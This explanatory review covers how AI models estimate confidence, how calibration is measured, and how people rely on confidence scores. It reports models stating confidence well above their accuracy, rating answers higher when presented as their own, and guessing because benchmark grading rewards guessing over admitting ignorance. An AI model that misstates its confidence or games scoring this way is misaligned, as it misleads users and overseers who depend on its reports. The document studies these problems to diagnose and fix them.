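# When AI systems misjudge their own confidence: the consequences for people and institutions

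## What is a model's confidence, and what makes it accurate?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Many networks also estimate the probability that each of their answers is correct, and this estimate is called the network's confidence. People and software use it to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether her airline ticket allows a free change of date, and it says yes. She can ring the airline to check, but that means half an hour on hold, which she would pay about $20 to avoid. If she trusts the chatbot and it is wrong, she owes a $150 fee. If the answer has a 95% chance of being right, her expected loss from trusting it is 5% of $150, or $7.50, so the call isn't worth making. At 80%, the expected loss is $30, so she should ring. The call is worth making whenever the chance is below about 87%, so she needs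 an accurate indication of the chatbot's confidence to decide.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest case is a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It computes a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's answer is "cat" and its confidence is 67%. Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that 67% of such answers are right. (The similarity score of a face-recognition system can look like the same kind of number, but it measures how alike two faces look to an algorithm, which is not the probability that they match.)

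A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities provide a measure of confidence with little extra work. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities that two models assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct, and the probability is split between them. For short open answers, Steyvers and colleagues therefore showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence.

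Chatbot users do not normally see any of these figures. They can ask the model for a percentage, but this stated confidence is generated as text and may not match the token probabilities. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that studies consistently find token-based confidence better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found the same when they asked models to rate their confidence in their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". But the ratings still helped to predict when a model would decline to answer after the researchers accounted for the token probabilities, so they carried some information that the token probabilities did not.

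A model's confidence is often conveyed only by its wording, without a number. "I am not sure that the answer is A" conveys low confidence and a flat assertion conveys high confidence, but the reader has to guess what probability each one stands for.

In each of these forms, confidence is about a single answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from uncertainty, which is the spread of a model's belief over all possible answers.

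### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be accurate in two senses, and a model can do well in one while failing in the other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

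$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. The simplest measure of the gap is average confidence minus average accuracy. For example, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across eleven models.

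A single average can hide a lot, since overconfidence on some answers may cancel underconfidence on others. The usual remedy is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence (often 10 or 15), compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

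Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A score of zero is perfect. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident, underconfident or a mixture of both.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" (some papers write AUROC). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. If the $N_R$ right answers have confidences $r_i$ and the $N_W$ wrong answers have confidences $w_j$, then

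$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W} \sum_{i=1}^{N_R} \sum_{j=1}^{N_W} \Bigl[\mathbf{1}(r_i > w_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(r_i = w_j)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some papers print the formula without the term for ties. That hardly matters for token probabilities, which seldom coincide exactly, but stated percentages coincide all the time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models and found most of the stated confidence piled up on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

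### Two models with the same accuracy

Take two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 99% | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| B | 90% | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |

Model A gives every answer 80% confidence, and 80% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 0. Because its right and wrong answers get the same confidence, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

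Model B is overconfident by 4 percentage points in the answers it gives at 99% confidence and by 32.5 points in those it gives at 90%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.154. For the AUC, the 80 right and 20 wrong answers form 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 of them, and the two answers have the same confidence in 57 × 3 + 23 × 17 = 562. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (969 + 281) / 1,600, or about 0.78.

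Which model is more useful depends on what the user does with the figure. Suppose 100 travellers are in the position described above, each with one answer, and only 40 can get through to the airline. With Model A, they have no way to choose who should call, and 40 random calls will catch 8 of the 20 errors on average. With Model B, the 40 whose answers have 90% confidence should call, and they will catch 17.

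Now suppose that everyone who rings gets through, and that each traveller follows the break-even rule and rings whenever confidence is below 87%. Under Model A all 100 ring, at a total cost of $2,000, and nobody pays a fee. Under Model B nobody rings, because both of its confidence figures are above 87%, and the 20 errors cost $3,000. Model B's ranking doesn't help travellers who trust its stated percentages. If they knew from past records that its "99%" answers are right 95% of the time and its "90%" answers 57.5% of the time, 40 would ring and 3 would pay the fee, for a total of $1,250, well below Model A's $2,000.

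So Model B's fault is easier to repair. Relabelling its two groups brings the ECE to 0 without changing the AUC, because the answers stay in the same order. Relabelling a constant 80% cannot show which answers to check. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a more extreme version of Model B, in which confidence is 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Discrimination is then perfect, but anyone who reads 99% as a probability will accept every error.

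Both imaginary models are realistic. When Wang and colleagues trained a language model with a reward for calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but its AUC did not improve. The training had moved the stated figures towards the average accuracy without making them more useful for identifying errors. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence obtained from a model's stated figure, its internal activity and the consensus in its behaviour. The three methods' ECEs ran from 0.036 to 0.043, too close to tell apart. But resolution, the degree to which accuracy differs between answers with high and low confidence, was more than twice as high for the consensus measure as for the stated figure. The comparison is somewhat weakened because the pooled figures cover different questions for each method.

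A third measure, the Brier score, combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.160 and Model B 0.169, which makes them look nearly equivalent. After relabelling, Model B scores 0.126. A single number is useful for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether a poor score comes from the percentages or from the ordering.

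Servajean and Servajean point out that a higher AUC may reflect better answers without better judgement about them, because a model that is better at the task has more information to draw on when it rates its answers. They recommend a ratio from psychology that compares the information a model uses in its confidence ratings with the information available from the task. A ratio of 1 means the model uses all the available information. GPT-5 and two other models scored below 1 on all three tasks in the study.

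### Why a calibrated model still makes confident errors

Calibration is a property of many answers together. A single answer is either right or wrong, which cannot show whether 80% was the correct confidence for it. If a service gives a million answers at a perfectly calibrated 99%, 10,000 of them will be wrong. Better calibration will not remove these errors, because the 99% already accounts for them. The wrong answers carry the same 99% as the right ones, so people who receive them cannot tell from the number that they are wrong.

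*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that return a confidence with each decision. One of them, Jev, gave 819 answers in Portuguese with a confidence of 0.97 or more, and 6 were wrong. That is under 1%, below the 3% that a confidence of 0.97 would allow. Of the 728 answers with a confidence of 1.00, which taken literally allows no errors, 4 were wrong.

ECE also depends on which answers are included. For another model in the same audit, it was 0.045 over all the Portuguese requests and 0.312 over those in the date-and-time category. Part of that gap arises because ECE tends to come out too high in small groups, but according to the audit the difference is still large enough to matter. A person who uses such a system only for dates and times gets little benefit from its low overall ECE.

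### How researchers came to measure it

Much of the current work goes back to Guo and colleagues, who compared an older five-layer image classifier with a newer 110-layer one on a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the old one, because its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a network for putting more probability on the correct label. Once a large network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and it stays that confident on new pictures, where it makes mistakes. In one run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, and the trend did not last. *Revisiting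 the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, so higher accuracy does not have to mean worse calibration.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, is the early reference on confidence in language models. Its largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with model size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. When models were trained only on trivia, their predictions had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions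 and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on a test of completing passages of text. Calibration on the unfamiliar tasks was often poor, and the models were mostly underconfident. A confidence estimate that works on one kind of question therefore needs to be tested again on other kinds.

Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied models trained only to predict text. They also tested a version trained further on human preferences, the kind of training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Its probabilities were badly miscalibrated, although a single uniform adjustment largely corrected them on three tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such training also made GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, less well calibrated. OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4, but according to Hu and colleagues, no major model release since then has included an explicit evaluation of calibration.

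## How wrong are current models about their own accuracy, and why?

The nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy mentioned above comes from a study by Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance. Five of the eleven models they tested are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are chat models, which answer more directly: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

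The models answered five sets of questions and stated a probability that each answer was right. For a sixth set, HaluEval, they instead stated the probability that ready-made answers were right, about half of which were deliberately false.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Ready-made answers (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% | +17 |
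| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Predicting lifespans (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

These are averages over the eleven models, calculated from the study's detailed results. Weighted by the number of questions, they are 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published 88% and 79%, but the gap is nine points in each case.

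The models were overconfident where they did badly and underconfident where they did well, so two models can misjudge their accuracy in opposite directions on the same questions. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time but stated 86% confidence, while o3 was right 97% of the time but stated 82%.

### A test with known odds

A single right or wrong answer cannot show what its confidence should have been, and Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to get around this. A typical question gives the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached, such as a man who has lived to 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a certain margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true probability:

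$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here $a$ is the age already reached, $s$ the sex, $k$ the guess and $r$ the margin. $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The researchers can make a question harder by narrowing the margin alone.

At the hardest level, a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At the easiest, a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

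Reasoning models and chat models guessed about equally well. Their guesses fell within the margin 54.2% and 52.8% of the time, respectively, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. But the reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, close to their actual accuracy, while the chat models stated 66.5%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Nearly all of the difference between the groups was therefore in how well they judged their guesses. Claude Haiku 3 had the worst ECE, at 0.267, and its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

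Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and found strong evidence in about half of o3's responses and more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memorisation cannot fully explain the reasoning models' advantage, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of it and had an ECE of 0.037 on its 692 clean responses. More seriously, the advantage did not carry over to every task. On reading comprehension, the reasoning models' average ECE was about 0.14, compared with 0.16 for the chat models.

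### Why confidence is too high on hard questions

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this pattern too, and call it the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and are underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

A model might answer 60% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones correctly but be unable to distinguish the two kinds. If it assigns 75% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated over an equal mix of the two, but overconfident by 15 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 15 on the easy ones.

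Real models can partly tell. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on questions of a certain difficulty, $m$ its average accuracy over all questions, and $k$ the fraction of a change in accuracy that shows up in its confidence. If the model is right about its overall average, its confidence at that difficulty is

$$c = m + k(a - m), \quad \text{so its overconfidence is} \quad c - a = (1-k)(m - a).$$

This is positive on questions harder than average and negative on easier ones, and it disappears only when $k$ is 1. Between the widest and narrowest margins in LifeEval, the true probability fell by 82 percentage points while stated confidence fell by 46, so $k$ was about 0.56.

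In LifeEval, however, each question includes its margin, so the models had the information they needed to judge its difficulty but did not make full use of it. Not knowing the difficulty may still explain the effect on trivia.

The effect also means that the average gap depends as much on the test as on the models. Michael and colleagues accept that part of the 9-point gap they found arose because they included hard questions. An easier test would have produced a smaller gap, or underconfidence.

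### Models released in 2026

All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025. Measurements of newer models cover scattered, narrow tasks, but they suggest that the best models have improved.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models were graded by Brier score, where lower is better and a model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the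 test. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the gap does not reflect calibration alone.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two leading models added in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested how well models sorted texts into categories for researchers. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had expected calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) between 0.066 and 0.075, while the other 16 language models were all above 0.157.

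A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on one task may not be as well calibrated on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on reading charts, where its stated confidence averaged 98% and it was right 97% of the time. When it had to find and combine facts from a folder of financial documents, it was right 83% of the time if the folder held only relevant documents and 79% if it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that models in this document test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, which would make their stated confidence useless for finding errors. But the test had only 41 questions, and some of the study's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

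A model can also state its confidence before it starts a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then attempt 87 of them. Its forecasts distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it didn't somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71.

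Hu and colleagues reject the idea that progress will fix calibration by itself. Their main evidence is a 2025 study in which models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters accumulated errors at about the same rate as they generated text. Error accumulation is different from stated confidence in an answer, however, and the largest of those models is small by current standards. The 2026 results are compatible with steady improvement among the leading models, but newer models aren't always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation.

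### Grading that rewards guessing

Noise accounts for errors in both directions. Several features of how developers train and test models push towards overconfidence in particular.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading encourages models to guess. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) summarise the argument in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model never loses points by guessing.

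Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and two models both know 70 of the answers and have no idea about the other 30. The first says "I don't know" 30 times and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30 and, on average, scores 77.5 with 22.5 wrong answers. It ranks higher, although the first model gives no wrong answers. Developers who select for higher scores will end up with the second model.

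The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make a confident error cost more than an admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is more than zero only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. The second model's score then drops to 55, below the first model's 70. A three-point penalty raises the threshold to 75%.

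This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain. It does not fully explain why their confidence is too high, because a model could guess and label the guess 25%. But ordinary grading ignores the label, so nothing in the score keeps it accurate. Hu and colleagues report that the same problem affects reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for the good ones. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, calibration gets worse. (Rewards that take confidence into account are among the remedies discussed later.)

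Human preferences may add to chatbots' overconfidence. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human ratings of answers. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, and a chatbot trained on those scores learns to sound confident.

### Training for conversation

Instruction tuning teaches a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to follow requests and hold a conversation. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen poor calibration after this kind of training, but either the tuning itself or the chat format in which people use tuned models could have caused it.

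In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format. They gave multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to six models with published base and tuned versions. The base versions answered in plain text. The tuned versions answered once in plain text and once in the chat format, which uses markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. The researchers measured confidence as the token probability of each option.

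| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68% | 0.06 |
| Tuned, plain text | 72% | 0.19 |
| Tuned, chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

Tuning improved accuracy by about 4 points but tripled the expected calibration error (ECE). The chat format made calibration slightly worse. The tuned models were also generally worse calibrated when the researchers asked them to rate their confidence as a percentage or in words.

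A second experiment tested whether models favour their own answers. The researchers showed a model a question with one of the four options as the answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, with everything else the same. The researchers tested all four options this way, including those the model would not have chosen.

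Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average increase was 16 points with token probabilities, 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal ratings. It varied a good deal between models: with stated percentages, it was 35 points in the larger version of Qwen3, a Chinese model, and under 2 points in the larger Llama 3.1. The answers were identical whether or not they appeared to be the model's own, so the increase cannot come from the model having better reasons for its own choices.

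This may also have affected the HaluEval results above, because Michael and colleagues told the models that the ready-made answers were their own earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident in these answers on average, although only 52% were true. The effect is not universal, since o3 was 54% confident in the same answers.

The six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested are fairly small by current standards, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It is unknown whether tuning does as much damage to calibration in the largest commercial models, but the nearly calibrated results from July 2026 suggest that it does not have to.

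### What a stated percentage measures

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) questions whether a stated percentage is even an attempt to estimate the chance of being right, which the discussion so far has assumed. In the experiment, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and had to either commit to sending it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

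Kumaran measured how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model kept from those it withdrew. Both measures are AUCs, so they can be compared directly. The main experiment tested four models without extended reasoning on two question sets, giving eight combinations.

Verbal confidence ratings predicted correctness with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.65, not far above chance. Their AUC for the later decision was higher in all eight combinations, typically by 0.13. For percentages, the typical difference was 0.20, excluding one combination in which Google's Gemma 4 stated 100% on more than 98% of the questions. Token probabilities identified right answers better (0.62 to 0.80) and predicted the decision about equally well. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models.

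Such a result could arise simply because the model keeps an answer whenever its confidence is above some threshold. Its confidence would then predict the decision very well, even if it were a genuine but poor estimate of correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer but was close to useless for predicting whether the answer was right. The test isn't conclusive, because token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer, but it makes it likely that stated confidence contains something unrelated to correctness.

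Evidence from inside the models supports this. In two Gemma models, internal activity recorded just after an answer predicted whether the model would later withdraw it, before the model had been offered that choice. In Gemma 4, artificially shifting this activity in a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

If Kumaran is right, a model's stated confidence of 90% mostly indicates that the model will keep its answer. That helps predict what the model will do next, but is much less useful for deciding whether to believe the answer.

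### When the right answer is missing or out of date

A reliable model would notice when none of the available answers is good. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%, and both picked a wrong answer the rest of the time.

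GPT-5 looks worse by that measure, but its confidence was more informative. GPT-5's confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence (at least 80%) in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A doctor would have been better off with GPT-5 if they ignored every answer given with less than 80% confidence, but with GPT-4o if they saw only the answers.

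The test is somewhat unfair. If a model can identify the correct treatment but the list omits it, the model has enough information, so the replacement option is not strictly true either. "None of these" would have been a better option, though Kadavath and colleagues found that such an option also harmed calibration.

In another part of the study, the researchers left the questions intact but added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed, which they count as a failure, but accuracy barely changed either. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident on these questions, so lowering its confidence would have widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The test that removed details is much stronger evidence of a problem than the warnings are.

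In everyday use, the information a model lacks is often a recent change. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims on the most sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

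Full Fact did not ask for percentages, so its results do not measure expected calibration error (ECE). They show the kind of overconfidence most users encounter, which is a claim made without the caveat it needs. Outdated facts may be especially hard for a model to flag, because the answer was correct when the training text was written and nothing in that text indicates that it has since changed.

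### What developers publish

Developers seldom tell buyers or users how well calibrated their models are. Hu and colleagues checked the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other developers published with major releases after GPT-4, and found no calibration measurements in any of them. Some reports include tests of factual accuracy, but these do not compare accuracy with confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reached the same result in a separate check of nine model families, though they said they might have missed isolated cases.

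This evidence does not quite cover every major release since GPT-4. Hu and colleagues' list ends with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the other review adds Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither covers GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 or anything later, so they cannot show whether developers have resumed the practice for their newest models.

Developers could correct this omission with little extra work. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, measuring calibration requires only a confidence level and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and developers already produce the marks for most of the benchmarks they publish. Outside researchers can fill part of the gap by asking released models for percentages, as most of the studies above did. But they cannot measure how much calibration a commercial model lost during tuning unless its developer also gives them the base version.

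## How do people respond when an AI shows a confidence score?

A badly calibrated confidence score causes harm only when someone acts on it. Ideally, people would trust answers that score above a certain level and check the rest. Researchers have tested how close people come to this, mostly by asking volunteers to answer questions with advice from an AI.

### How experiments separate good reliance from bad

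Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better by checking it or deciding alone. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance more simply, as accepting incorrect AI predictions, but this includes people who would have got the answer wrong anyway and so lose nothing by accepting a wrong one.

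Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against better evidence or judgement. It can cause overreliance, but people also accept wrong answers because they lack the time or means to check them.

Many experiments record a participant's answer twice, once before she sees the AI's advice and once after, because researchers cannot tell from her final answer alone whether she relied on the AI. If she and the AI give the same wrong answer, she may have followed its advice or made the same mistake independently.

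| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Good rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Good acceptance |

When a person's first answer and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong, following the advice doesn't change whether the person is correct. Several of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) use a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people change to the AI's answer. It doesn't separate switches that correct a mistake from switches that introduce one.

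Asking people for an answer first may lead them to defend it, which is a drawback because most chatbot users ask a question without writing down a guess.

### Confidence that matches the answer, and confidence that misleads

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw it again with advice from a simulated AI and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on exactly half of the puzzles, which was still much better than the 26% or so that participants in a pilot study got right alone.

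Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with matching labels, but by only 2 points on those with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated, but even a calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong, and these labels never marked a wrong answer as confident. "Perfect discrimination" describes them better, since their AUC is 1. The reversed labels have an AUC of 0, which is worse than random. The experiment therefore compares an ideal signal with a misleading one. An ordinary overconfident model falls between the two, because its more confident answers are usually still more likely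 to be correct.

The study also measured which mistakes people made by comparing the odds of the harmful outcome with the odds of the good one. A ratio above 1 means the harmful outcome was more common.

| Situation | Harmful outcome | Matching label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, advice wrong | Ending up wrong (automation bias) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Person wrong, advice right | Staying wrong (conservatism bias) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

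High confidence made wrong advice more persuasive, but participants who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than not. Low confidence on right advice had a stronger effect, because most participants who needed the advice ignored it. Participants could solve few of the puzzles alone, so they needed advice often. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably came from participants relying too little on the advice.

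People could have produced these results without noticing whether the labels were reliable, simply by following high-confidence advice and ignoring low-confidence advice. That strategy works only when the labels are reliable. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when they weren't, because participants rated advice with reliable labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the level of confidence shown made a bigger difference to the ratings, which were 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

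People could hardly have learned to use the labels, because they pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven. The matching and reversed labels also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles may explain part of the 18-point difference.

### Ordinary miscalibration is hard to notice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibration in the usual sense, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people in three groups of 42 decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, compared with 65% for people working alone, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

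Participants practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were right. They then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and went on to 30 more photographs.

Of the people with the underconfident AI, 29% described it correctly, as did 26% of those with the overconfident AI, which is no better than guessing among three options. Ten photographs were too few to judge the AI's calibration, even if participants had known which answers were right, because a well-calibrated AI with 80% confidence would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

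Although most participants did not notice the miscalibration, it affected their decisions. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. The rate of not switching to a right AI answer was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one. (These last two rates are high because, as the study defines them, they seem to include cases where the person's first answer was already right.)

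In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. They also marked every practice answer and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end.

| AI's average confidence | Described correctly, no help | Described correctly, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
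| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The help improved detection but not decisions. None of the differences in accuracy gain between the two experiments is statistically significant. Over 30 photographs, calibrated confidence added three to four correct answers, while miscalibrated confidence added about two, with or without help.

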